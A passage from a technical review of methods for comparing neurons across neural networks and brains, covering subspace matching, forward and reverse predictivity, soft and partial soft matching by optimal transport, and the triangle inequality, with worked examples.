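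The ReLU could also be responsible. Suppose the value of a neuron in Net2 before the ReLU is the sum of the values of two neurons in Net1 before theirs. If the values in Net1 are −1 and 2 on one image and −3 and 2 on another, the sums are 1 and −1. After the ReLU, the two neurons in Net1 have activations 0 and 2 on both images, but the neuron in Net2 has activation 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No function of the two activations in Net1 can therefore predict the activation in Net2, even though the relation was exactly linear before the ReLU.

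Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, compared networks trained from different seeds. The networks were based on AlexNet, with softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) as the nonlinearity and added noise to imitate real neurons. The researchers recorded activations on 10,000 images, fitted regressions on 80% of them and tested on the rest. Before the nonlinearity, the activations of two networks were close to linearly related in every layer. After the nonlinearity, the relation was only moderately linear, especially in intermediate layers, but the linear relation returned in the next layer. Predictions improved substantially when the researchers inverted the softplus, fitted a linear mapping and applied the softplus again.

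ReLU has no inverse because it turns all negative values into zero, but one can still compare ReLU networks by their pre-ReLU values. If the same pattern holds in Li and colleagues' networks, conv3 to conv5 may be much more alike than the errors suggest. That would not show whether their codes are slightly or fully distributed, because Thobani and colleagues did not limit how many neurons could contribute to a prediction.

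### Matching groups of neurons to groups

If several neurons in each network jointly represent the same thing, it makes sense to match the groups. Li and colleagues did this for conv1 by repeatedly merging the two neurons or clusters with the largest average weight in the sparse mapping, until only one cluster remained. Most of the smallest clusters contained one neuron from each network, and some of the larger ones contained four from each.

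Their correlation-based clusters, such as the one of neurons that respond to green objects, came from another method, spectral clustering. It places strongly correlated neurons close together and divides them into a chosen number of clusters, 40 for conv1 and 100 for the other layers. Membership in such a cluster shows that the neurons are correlated, but not that those from one network can predict those from the other.

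Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, make this a requirement. Let $\mathbf z$ be a neuron's tuning curve. The span of a group is the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' tuning curves. Groups $X$ and $Y$ form an $\epsilon$-approximate match if every neuron in each group is close to the span of the other:

$$\operatorname{dist}(\mathbf z_x,\operatorname{span}(\mathbf z_Y)) \le \epsilon\|\mathbf z_x\| \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{dist}(\mathbf z_y,\operatorname{span}(\mathbf z_X)) \le \epsilon\|\mathbf z_y\|$$

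When $\epsilon=0$, the match is exact and the two spans are equal. Neurons $a$ and $b$ together exactly match $y_1$ and $y_2$ together, but no smaller groups among these four neurons match exactly.

The union of two matches is also a match, because adding neurons to a group can only enlarge its span. The union of all matches is therefore the largest match, called the maximum match. A simple match is one that is not a union of smaller matches. If both networks in the example also had a neuron $c$, uncorrelated with the others, the maximum match would contain all six neurons. It would consist of two simple matches, one pairing $c$ with $c$ and one pairing $\{a,b\}$ with $\{y_1,y_2\}$.

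Wang and colleagues prove that every match is a union of simple matches. If a match is not simple, it is by definition a union of smaller ones. Each of those is either simple or can be divided again, and the process must stop because the number of neurons is finite. There may be more than one way to divide a match. If matches are exact and no neuron is a weighted sum of others in its own network, there are at most as many simple matches as neurons. Approximate matches can be more numerous and harder to find.

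The algorithm for finding the maximum match starts with all neurons in both layers and removes any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot predict within the tolerance. It repeats this until nothing changes, because removing one neuron can leave another without a match. Suppose layer X has only the neuron $a$, while layer Y has $(a+c)/\sqrt2$ and $c$. Y predicts $a$ perfectly, but X cannot predict either neuron of Y accurately. The algorithm removes both neurons of Y, which leaves nothing to predict $a$, so it removes $a$ too and the maximum match is empty.

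Wang and colleagues applied the method to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, training five networks from different seeds for each experiment. Similarity, measured as the share of neurons in the maximum match, was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It was higher near the input, where both networks process the same images with small filters, and sometimes near the output, where accurate networks must give similar answers. Even in these layers, they found few simple matches between small groups. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns the same representation in two networks.

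That contrasts with the close pairs that Li and colleagues found in conv1. Part of the reason may be the strict standard for a match. For centred tuning curves, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a relative distance of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 are 0.44 apart and do not match at $\epsilon=0.4$. Every neuron in a group must also meet the standard, whereas Li and colleagues averaged their prediction errors. Wang and colleagues also mostly used activations after the ReLU, which may hide linear relations here too. They leave open whether the networks really differ so much or subspace matching is a poor measure.

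*Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) argues that subspace match is a poor measure because two groups of neurons can fail to match even when their spans are isomorphic, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other. But any two spans with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. By that standard, two neurons that respond to colours would be equivalent to two that respond to shapes. The paper's numerical example is also mistaken, since a neuron in one hidden layer has the same activations on both inputs as a neuron in the other layer.

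### Prediction depends on direction

The layers with $a$ in X and $(a+c)/\sqrt2$ and $c$ in Y also show why a prediction score should be reported with its direction. Y explains 100% of the variance in X, but X explains half the variance of $(a+c)/\sqrt2$ and none of $c$, an average of 25%. A one-way score can therefore be perfect even if the predicting network contains much that the predicted one lacks.

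This matters in neuroscience, where researchers often judge a model of the brain by how well its neurons predict recorded ones (forward predictivity). In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also predicted the model's neurons from recordings in macaque IT cortex. The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which accompanied the journal version. Models that explained about half the variance in the recordings often had neurons that the recordings could not predict. Predictions between monkeys were symmetric, so Muzellec and Kar attribute the asymmetry to a real difference between models and brains.

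The number of source neurons also affects these scores. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) compares a ResNet-50 layer with 168 recording sites in IT cortex, using responses to 3,200 images. The forward regressions, from model to brain, could draw on far more neurons than the reverse ones. A symmetric result between monkeys rules out this difference as the explanation only if the number of recorded neurons differs as much between the monkeys as between model and brain.

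Kostousov and colleagues combined the two scores with an index from Muzellec and Kar, the harmonic mean:

$$\text{BPI} = \frac{2R_{\text{fwd}}R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}}$$

A forward score of 50% and a reverse score of 10% give an index of 17%, whereas their ordinary average is 30%, so a high forward score cannot make up for poor reverse predictivity. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that concentrated the layer's variance in fewer directions. In the models with the strongest concentration, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% and the index from about 20% to 31%, while forward predictivity fell.

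The higher index doesn't necessarily mean that the model gained features found in the brain. If a layer varies in fewer directions, there are fewer that the recordings could fail to predict. In the extreme case, all its neurons would copy a single signal present in the recordings, and reverse predictivity would be perfect even though the layer had lost almost everything else. Kostousov and colleagues also tested only one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings.

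Few-to-one comparisons of two artificial networks should likewise report both directions. In their clustering, Li and colleagues reused the weights from Net1 to Net2 for the reverse direction by exchanging rows and columns. This gives the correct reverse mapping in the example with $a$ and $b$, but not in general.

### Choosing the penalty, the signs and the number of predictors

The number of predictors that a LASSO mapping uses depends on the strength of the penalty, and so do comparisons between layers. The number can be ambiguous even at a fixed strength. If X contains two copies of a neuron, the penalty is the same whether one copy has a weight of 1 or each has a weight of 0.5, and the predictions are identical. Kostousov and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so divides the weight equally between the copies. But ridge regression rarely sets any weight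 to exactly zero, so it cannot be used to find how few neurons would be enough.

Negative weights let a mapping construct a neuron by subtraction. Without them, $a$ and $b$ still predict $y_1$ perfectly, but the best prediction of $y_2$ uses $a$ alone and explains half the variance, so the average variance explained falls from 100% to 75%. If a match should mean that neurons respond to the same things, excluding negative weights is reasonable. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) uses a strict version of this approach, with sparse, positive weights that predict brain regions only from model neurons with the same preference, for example face-selective regions from face-selective neurons. If the question is what the next layer could compute, there is no reason to exclude negative weights, because that layer can also subtract.

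Limiting the number of predictors matters just as much. If a target is an equal mix of ten uncorrelated neurons, the best single neuron explains 10% of its variance, five explain 50% and all ten explain 100%. Any cut-off between "few" and "many" is arbitrary here, so it is better to report how accuracy changes with the number of predictors. Without a limit, the score no longer depends on which axes the source network uses. It can also become meaningless on small samples, since 100 neurons with linearly independent tuning curves can fit any target exactly on 100 inputs. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy on inputs they did not use for fitting.

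Thobani and colleagues propose choosing the mapping empirically, by finding the strictest set of mappings that still predicts as accurately as possible between members of one population, such as mice or networks trained from different seeds. When they used a flexible seven-layer network as the mapping between their networks, it predicted activations about as well as the method that inverts the softplus, but was worse at telling different layers apart. This is a reason to avoid unnecessary flexibility, but it doesn't determine how few neurons a prediction should use, because the mapping they preferred can combine any number.

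## Matching layers of different sizes and leaving neurons unmatched

One-to-one matching requires both layers to have the same number of neurons. Semi-matching and few-to-one mappings work at any size, but their scores depend on the direction of the comparison and don't reflect how many neurons respond to each feature. Another option is to give each neuron in the smaller layer a different partner and leave the surplus neurons in the larger layer unmatched. If layer X contains neurons $a$ and $b$, and layer Y contains two copies of $a$ and one of $b$, this rule gives a perfect score, as does semi-matching in both directions. Khosla and Williams object that both rules tend to make a wide layer look similar to everything, so two unrelated layers can each match a third one perfectly. They propose soft matching instead, which can split a neuron among several partners.

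### Dividing a neuron's weight

Soft matching gives each layer a total weight of 1 and divides it equally among the neurons. Each neuron in X therefore has weight $1/N_x$ and each neuron in Y has weight $1/N_y$. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much weight moves from each neuron in X to each neuron in Y. All the weight has to leave X, and every neuron in Y has to receive exactly its share:

$$\sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_x},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_y},\qquad P_{ij}\ge 0$$

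Mathematicians call the set of all such plans the transportation polytope. Khosla and Williams compare the problem to shipping goods between warehouses, where each sender has $1/N_x$ units in stock and each receiver needs $1/N_y$. Moving one unit from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ costs the squared distance between their tuning curves. Finding the cheapest plan is an optimal transport problem, and the square root of the lowest cost is the soft matching distance:

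$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2}$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have unit length. Moving weight from $a$ to a copy of $a$ costs nothing, while moving it from $b$ to $a$ costs $\|a-b\|^2=2$ per unit. This is a cheapest plan for the example above:

| | Y: $a$, copy 1 | Y: $a$, copy 2 | Y: $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X: $a$** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **X: $b$** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
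| **Total** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The two copies of $a$ in Y have a total weight of 2/3, but $a$ in X has a weight of only 1/2. Every plan must therefore move a weight of at least 1/6 from $b$ to $a$. The squared distance is 2 · 1/6 = 1/3, so the distance is about 0.58.

The distance depends only on the proportions of each kind of neuron. If Y had two copies of both $a$ and $b$, its distance from X would be 0. In the earlier case, where one layer has 99 As and one B and the other has one A and 99 Bs, 98% of the weight would have to move between unlike neurons. The drawback is that splitting a neuron into two copies changes the distance even though the network's function stays the same, unless one merges duplicates first, as Kutomanov does.

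### Why equal sizes give one-to-one matching

If both layers have $N$ neurons, splitting weight never lowers the cost below that of the best one-to-one matching. For example, when each layer has two neurons, the plan depends only on the weight $p$ that $x_1$ sends to $y_1$. Then $x_1$ must send $1/2-p$ to $y_2$, and $x_2$ must send $1/2-p$ to $y_1$ and $p$ to $y_2$. The cost is linear in $p$, so it reaches its minimum at $p=0$ or $p=1/2$, and both of these plans are one-to-one matchings.

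The same holds for larger layers. Suppose a plan splits a neuron's weight, so that one of the plan's entries lies strictly between 0 and $1/N$. That entry's row adds up to $1/N$, so it must contain another such entry. The second entry's column must then contain another, and so on, until the path closes into a loop. Now alternately add and subtract a small amount around the loop. The row and column totals stay the same, and the cost changes in proportion to the amount. If this raises the cost, swapping the additions and subtractions lowers it, so we can always choose a version that doesn't raise it. We increase the amount until some entry reaches zero, then repeat until no split entries remain. The result is a permutation matrix with each 1 replaced by $1/N$.

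Khosla and Williams derive this result from two facts. The corners of the set of possible plans are the permutations (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem), and a linear cost always has a minimum at a corner. Plans that split weight may tie with the best permutation, but none can have a lower cost.

The one-to-one distance in their paper sums the squared distances of the $N$ pairs, whereas soft matching averages them, so the one-to-one distance is $\sqrt N$ times the soft matching distance. For the three-by-three table of correlations in the discussion of one-to-one matching, the one-to-one distance is 1.55 and the soft matching distance is 0.89. Averaging makes more sense for layers of different sizes, since a sum would grow with the number of neurons.

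We can also use the theorem to define soft matching without splitting any neurons. If we make three copies of each neuron in $\{a,b\}$ and two of each neuron in $\{a,a,b\}$, we get two layers of six neurons, $\{a,a,a,b,b,b\}$ and $\{a,a,a,a,b,b\}$. The best one-to-one matching pairs five of the six with an identical neuron. This method works for layers of any two sizes, because dividing a plan's weight evenly among the copies doesn't change its cost.

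For layers of different sizes, removing loops from the plan leaves at most $N_x+N_y-1$ nonzero entries. With layers of 100 and 160 neurons, that is at most 259 of the 16,000 possible pairs, so most neurons have only a few partners.

### The distance and the correlation score

If all tuning curves are centred and have unit length, we can look for the plan with the highest average correlation instead of the lowest cost:

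$$s(X,Y)=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^{\top}y_j$$

The same plan solves both problems. Since $\|x_i-y_j\|^2=2-2x_i^{\top}y_j$ and the entries of $P$ add up to 1, the two are related by

$$d^2=2-2s$$

In the example, 5/6 of the weight moves between identical neurons and the rest between uncorrelated ones, so the score is 5/6 and the squared distance is 2 − 10/6 = 1/3. When the layers have equal sizes, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. Khosla and Williams describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but it can be negative. For example, if each layer has one neuron and the correlation between them is −1, the score is −1.

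The distance is more sensitive to small differences than the score. If 99% of the neurons in two layers are identical and the remaining 1% are uncorrelated with every neuron in the other layer, the score is 0.99 but the distance is 0.14. The score is easier to interpret, but the distance satisfies the triangle inequality.

To see why, we can treat each neuron as a point in a space with one axis per input, so that its tuning curve gives the coordinates. A layer is then a set of weighted points, which is a simple probability distribution. For any transport plan between two distributions, we can multiply each weight moved by the $p$-th power of the distance it moves and add up the results. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the $p$-th root of the smallest total that any plan achieves, and soft matching is the case $p=2$. Given a plan from X to Z and another from Z to Y, we can send the weight that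 arrives at each neuron of Z onwards in the proportions of the second plan. This gives a valid plan from X to Y, and the $p$-th root of its total is at most the sum of the $p$-th roots for the other two plans. This argument works only if all the weight passes through Z.

Scaling also matters when layers differ in size. Some measures divide a whole activation matrix by its total length, which gives each neuron in a larger layer a shorter tuning curve. The curves in $\{a,b\}$ would then have length 0.71 and those in $\{a,a,b,b\}$ length 0.5, so the distance between the layers would be 0.21 instead of 0. Scaling each neuron's tuning curve to unit length avoids this.

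*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) calculates a different score from the transport plan. It uses the plan as weights to predict each neuron in one layer from the other layer, and the score is the average correlation between predicted and actual responses. In our example, predicting Y from X with the plan in the table gives 0.90. Other plans have the same cost, and one of them, in which both copies of $a$ receive equal amounts from $b$, gives 0.97. Predicting X from Y gives 0.95. This score can therefore depend on the direction of prediction and on which of several equally good plans the software returns, whereas Khosla and Williams's score is always 5/6.

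The time needed to find the plan grows as $n^3\log n$ for layers of $n$ neurons, so soft matching has about the same practical limits as the Hungarian algorithm.

### Comparing models with brains and shallow networks with deep ones

Layers in artificial networks rarely have as many neurons as a brain region has recording sites, so comparing the two is a natural use for soft matching. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. They treated each voxel, a small volume of the scanned brain, as a neuron. Two of the classifiers were convolutional networks, one was a transformer and one combined the two designs. Linear regression from model to brain ranked them similarly for three groups of visual areas, the ventral, lateral and dorsal streams. Soft matching gave the convolutional networks higher scores than the transformers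 in the ventral stream. It also showed all the models matching that stream best, which Khosla and Williams note is expected because the ventral stream is associated with recognising objects. That agreement is only weak support for the metric, because there is no independent measurement of which model is most similar to the brain.

Whole networks can differ in depth as well as width. The usual approach is to match each layer with its most similar layer in the other network, which amounts to semi-matching for layers. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) instead apply optimal transport twice. They first calculate the soft matching cost for every pair of layers. They then treat the layers like neurons, giving each an equal share of its network's weight, and find the transport plan with the lowest total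 cost. If both networks have the same number of layers, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem again gives a one-to-one matching. Otherwise, a layer in the shallower network can correspond to several layers in the deeper one.

They tested this on six pairs of language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using activations for 2,552 prompts. In the resulting plans, early layers mostly corresponded to early layers and late layers to late ones, although the method doesn't require this order. Matching each layer separately gave much noisier plans.

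Shah and Khosla also used the plans to predict activations on held-out prompts. The correlation was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than with separately matched layers for all six pairs. However, much of this improvement may come from averaging several layers rather than from finding the right ones. When they randomly shuffled which layers corresponded but kept how the plan mixed them, the predictions were still better than with separately matched layers for four of the six pairs. The full method improved on the shuffled one by 0.01 to 0.05.

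### Leaving some of the weight unmatched

Soft matching has to find a place for every neuron. If a layer contains neurons with no counterpart, they still receive partners, and may take weight that would otherwise go to a better match. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, therefore match only a fraction $s$ of the weight:

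$$\sum_j T_{ij}\le\frac{1}{N_x},\qquad \sum_i T_{ij}\le\frac{1}{N_y},\qquad \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=s,\qquad T_{ij}\ge0$$

The plan $T$ now only has to satisfy upper limits on the weight that each neuron sends or receives. To find the optimal plan, one can turn the task back into an ordinary transport problem by adding a dummy neuron to each layer to absorb the unmatched weight $1-s$. Moving weight between a dummy and a real neuron adds nothing to the objective being minimized, while moving it between the dummies adds so much that the optimal plan never does so.

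When we compare $X=\{a,b\}$ with $Y=\{a,a,b\}$, we can match 5/6 of the weight between identical neurons. The remaining sixth, which belongs to $b$ in $X$ and to the copies of $a$ in $Y$, stays unmatched.

The choice of $s$ can also change who is paired with whom. Take the earlier table of correlations again:

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **X2** | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
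| **X3** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

With $s=1$, the best plan is the earlier one-to-one matching (X1–Y2, X2–Y1, X3–Y3), with an average correlation of 0.60. With $s=2/3$, the best plan leaves X3 and Y3 unmatched, and the average rises to 0.825. With $s=1/3$, it matches only X1 with Y1, a pair that appears in neither of the other plans, and the average is 0.9.

The mutual nearest neighbour rule that Dravid and colleagues used also leaves neurons unmatched, and the rule itself determines the number of pairs. Partial matching drops the weakest matches first, but the researcher has to choose how many to drop.

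Reducing $s$ never lowers the average correlation of the matched weight, so a high partial score means little unless the reader knows $s$. Kapoor and colleagues define their score as the sum of $T_{ij}\,x_i^{\top}y_j$. They describe it as the average correlation between paired neurons, but the sum must be divided by $s$ to give that average.

### Choosing the matched fraction

Kapoor and colleagues choose $s$ with a rule called the L-curve. They calculate the lowest cost $\zeta$ for a series of evenly spaced values of $s$ and look for the elbow, where the cost starts to rise sharply. To locate it, they find the value of $s$ with the largest second difference:

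$$\zeta_{i+1}-2\zeta_i+\zeta_{i-1}$$

For $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,a,b\}$, let $s$ increase in steps of 1/6. With squared distance as the cost, $\zeta$ is 0 at every step up to $s=5/6$ and 1/3 at $s=1$. The second difference is 1/3 at $s=5/6$ and 0 at all smaller values, so the rule picks $s=5/6$.

The elbow is this clear only if there is a gap between good and bad matches. Suppose instead that the neurons' correlations with their partners fall evenly from 1 to 0, and that the cost of a pair is one minus its correlation. The minimum cost of matching a fraction $s$ is then $s^2/2$, and the second difference is the same everywhere. Kapoor and colleagues warn that on such smooth curves the rule may respond to numerical noise, and that it often picks a value near one of the ends. They recommend looking at the curve and checking that the second difference at the chosen point is large. If it isn't, one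 can summarize the whole curve by the area under it instead of choosing a single $s$.

Smooth curves may be common in practice. In the first layer of Li and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, neurons' correlations with their best partners ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. If these correlations decline gradually over that range, no natural boundary separates matched from unmatched neurons.

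### Simulations with known counterparts

To test the method, Kapoor and colleagues generated artificial neurons in pairs. Both neurons in a pair mixed the same few underlying signals in different proportions, so they were similar but not identical. One layer contained one neuron from each of 100 pairs, plus 20 neurons of random noise. The other contained the 100 counterparts and 90 noise neurons. The L-curve rule left 90/190 of the weight unmatched, which is exactly the noise neurons' share of the larger layer. Soft matching had to match the noise neurons too.

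This result also shows that $s$ can differ from the fraction of neurons with a counterpart, which is how Kapoor and colleagues describe it. In the smaller layer, 100 of the 120 neurons (83%) have counterparts, but $s$ is only 100/190, or 53%, because each of these neurons has a weight of 1/120 and its counterpart can receive only 1/190.

In another simulation, Kapoor and colleagues compared a reference layer of 100 neurons with two models. Model A has counterparts for all 100, plus 60 noise neurons. Model B has 100 neurons, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference. They consider Model A the correct choice because it shares more neurons with the reference.

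| | Shared neurons | Size of model | Soft matching | Partial soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 160 | 0.339 | 0.715 |
| Model B | 80 | 100 | 0.415 | 0.645 |

Partial matching picks A, while soft matching picks B because shared neurons hold only 62.5% of A's weight but 80% of B's. If shared pairs are equally similar in both models and the other neurons contribute almost nothing, A's score should be 0.78 times B's, which is close to the actual ratio of 0.82. Soft matching thus roughly measures the share of the layers that corresponds. This is a mistake if the 60 extra neurons are measurement noise, as they may be in a brain recording, because noise should be ignored. But we can record an artificial network's activations exactly, so there 60 neurons without counterparts are a real difference.

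The partial score doesn't measure how many neurons are shared either. If the rule finds the right fraction for both models and shared pairs are equally similar, the average correlation should be the same for A and B. The difference between 0.715 and 0.645 must therefore come from how similar the pairs are or from the fractions that the rule selected. (These scores appear to be averages over the matched weight, since the undivided sum could not exceed 0.625 for A at the correct fraction.) If B's 80 shared neurons were exact copies and A's 100 were only similar, partial matching would score B higher. Counting the matched neurons is a better way to find out which model shares more. The counts would be 100 for A and 80 for B if the method separates signal from noise perfectly.

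### Ranking neurons in trained networks

We can rank neurons by how early they drop out as we lower $s$ step by step. Kapoor and colleagues did this in early, middle and late layers of two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They compared the ranking with two others.

The brute-force ranking removes each neuron in turn, repeats soft matching without it, permanently discards the neuron whose removal improves the match most, and starts again with the rest. The other alternative runs soft matching once, uses the resulting plan to predict each network's neurons from the other's, and ranks the neurons by the correlation between their predicted and actual responses.

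Removing the neurons ranked lowest by partial matching improved the alignment almost as much as removing those chosen by brute force. Ranking by correlation did much worse. One likely reason is that those correlations come from a plan in which every neuron must have a partner. As the three-by-three example shows, the best pairing can change once some neurons are removed.

Partial matching takes much less computation than brute force. Kapoor and colleagues give brute force a running time of $n^4\log n$, which covers testing each neuron once. The full procedure repeats these tests after every removal, so its running time grows as $n^5\log n$. For a layer of 512 channels, it requires about 131,000 soft matchings, whereas partial matching requires one calculation for each value of $s$.

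For each channel, they also generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Channels among the 10% with the most matched weight had nearly identical images to their partners in the other network, while the images for the bottom 10% looked quite different. This suggests that the method finds channels that detect the same thing, even though it doesn't use the generated images. However, the evidence consists of examples, with no numerical measure of similarity between the images. Kapoor and colleagues also used these subgroups to test whether well-matched neurons still line up after a rotation of the axes.

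### Matching voxels between people

Voxels in brain scans differ widely in reliability, which is a good reason to exclude some of them. Kapoor and colleagues compared scans from two people in six visual areas, the ventral (v) and dorsal (d) parts of V1, V2 and V3. As $s$ decreased, the remaining voxels had higher noise ceilings on average, even though the method doesn't use the noise ceiling, which measures how consistently a voxel responds when a person sees the same image again. The alignment score also rose, as it must when $s$ decreases.

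For a stricter test, they combined the voxels of two areas from each person, matched them without using the area labels, and measured the share of voxels paired with the corresponding area, which they call precision. If the areas have equal numbers of voxels, random matching gives a precision of about 0.5. The table compares soft matching, partial matching with the L-curve rule, and soft matching after removing all voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.3. The percentages show the share of voxels each method kept.

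| Areas | Soft matching | Partial matching | Noise ceiling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
| V1d and V3d | 0.803 | 0.878 (76%) | 0.828 (92%) |
| V1v and V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V1v and V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 (98%) | 0.913 (91%) |
| V2d and V3d | 0.638 | 0.643 (99%) | 0.643 (89%) |
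| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.800 | 0.832 (90%) | 0.821 (90%) |

(The paper's text gives 0.906 as the soft matching result for V1d and V2v, but in its table this is the result with the threshold.)

Partial matching has higher precision than soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas, but for ten of them the improvement is 0.01 or less. A simple reliability threshold does better than partial matching for eight pairs and worse for six, and both methods keep 90% of the voxels on average. The threshold is therefore almost as good when repeated measurements are available, but partial matching doesn't need them.

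The L-curve rule may explain some of the small improvements. It kept 99% of the weight for seven of the 15 pairs, and Kapoor and colleagues describe a choice so close to the end of the range as a warning sign.

### Restoring the triangle inequality

Partial matching can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose X contains only neuron $a$, Y contains only $b$, and Z contains both. With $s=1/2$, X and Y are both at distance 0 from Z, because half of Z's weight belongs to $a$ and half to $b$. But X and Y are at distance 1 from each other, because matching half their weight means moving it from $a$ to $b$. The example also violates the requirement that only equivalent layers have distance 0. This makes partial matching risky for grouping many networks by similarity, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons rather than as a strict metric.

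As a possible solution for clustering, they point to Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024), in *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions*. Instead of fixing the matched fraction, this metric balances the unmatched weight against the cost of matching the rest. Scale the distances between tuning curves so that the largest possible one is 1, and let $W_{1-\varepsilon}$ be the square root of the lowest cost of matching all but a fraction $\varepsilon$. The new distance is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which

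$$W_{1-\varepsilon}(X,Y)\le k\,\varepsilon$$

The number $k$ controls how much cost one accepts for a given amount of unmatched weight. For $k=1$ and the three layers above, the distances are:

| | X to Z | Z to Y | X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching distance | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Partial matching cost, $s=1/2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Raghvendra and colleagues' distance, $k=1$ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

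For example, half the weight moves from X to Z at zero cost, so matching all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight has a scaled cost of $1/2-\varepsilon$. Setting the square root of this cost equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.37$.

Raghvendra and colleagues prove that the triangle inequality always holds. If the plan from X to Z leaves out $\varepsilon_1$ and the plan from Z to Y leaves out $\varepsilon_2$, at least $1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$ of Z's weight takes part in both. By the triangle inequality for ordinary Wasserstein distance, moving this weight from X through Z to Y gives a transport distance, after taking the root, of at most $k\varepsilon_1+k\varepsilon_2$. So the distance from X to Y is at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. With a fixed fraction $s$, the plan from X to Y has to match as much weight as each of the other two, even though only $2s-1$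 is certain to pass through Z, which is zero in the example.

The metric is also less sensitive than the 2-Wasserstein distance to a few unusual neurons. Replacing 1% of a distribution with outliers at the largest possible distance can raise the 2-Wasserstein distance from 0 to 0.1, but it raises the new distance by at most 0.01. The new metric is less sensitive to chance differences between small samples too. Suppose half the neurons in a brain area behave like $a$ and half like $b$, and researchers record 100 neurons in each of two animals. The share of $a$ will typically differ by about six percentage points. On the scaled distances, this gives a 2-Wasserstein distance of roughly 0.2, compared with about 0.05 for the new metric with $k=1$. For distributions that don't consist of a few distinct types, the advantage over the 2-Wasserstein distance is proven only below four dimensions, and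 tuning curves over thousands of images have many more.

This distance requires choosing $k$ instead of $s$. At $k=0$, only identical tuning curves match, which makes the distance useless for separately trained networks. As $k$ grows, the distance approaches the 2-Wasserstein distance divided by $k$, and the protection against outliers disappears. Raghvendra and colleagues tested the metric by searching for similar images in noisy collections. They highlight the results with $k=1$ for handwritten digits and with $k=0.1$ for colour photographs of objects, so a value that works for one kind of data may not suit another. Neuron matching would need its own tests, for example on simulated layers whose shared neurons are known.

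## Desirable properties that exclude one another

Each matching rule so far lacks a property that seems reasonable. Semi-matching isn't symmetric, soft matching gives a different result when a neuron is merely split into two copies, and partial matching violates the triangle inequality. Some combinations of desirable properties are impossible for any matching rule, and the proofs take only a few lines.

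In these proofs, a layer is an unordered collection of unit-length tuning curves, in which duplicates count separately. A measure $d$ gives every pair of layers a distance of at least 0, and exactly 0 if they differ only in order. Each proof formalizes an intuition that certain changes to a layer shouldn't matter by requiring the distance between the original and changed layers to be zero or nearly zero. Applying the triangle inequality to a series of such changes then forces the distance to be zero between layers that the measure was supposed to tell apart.

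### What the triangle inequality is good for

The main argument for the triangle inequality, from *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, concerns surveys of many networks. If a clustering method groups networks X and Y because each is within 0.2 of Z, the inequality guarantees that X and Y are within 0.4 of each other. Without it, they could be as different as any two networks in the survey. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) gives the same warning about clustering.

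The inequality also speeds up searches. Suppose we want the network most similar to Q, have already found one at distance 0.2, and know that Q is at distance 1 from a reference network R. Any network within 0.8 of R must then be at least 0.2 from Q, so we can skip it. This saves a lot of work if every comparison requires solving an assignment problem.

Williams and colleagues also represented networks as points in ordinary Euclidean space, where standard regression methods apply. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances changed by at most about 5% for 48 mouse brain regions and about 10% for 2,000 image classifiers. They could use the points to predict a brain region's place in the anatomical hierarchy. Distances between points in such a space always satisfy the triangle inequality, so no arrangement of points can reproduce a dissimilarity that violates it.

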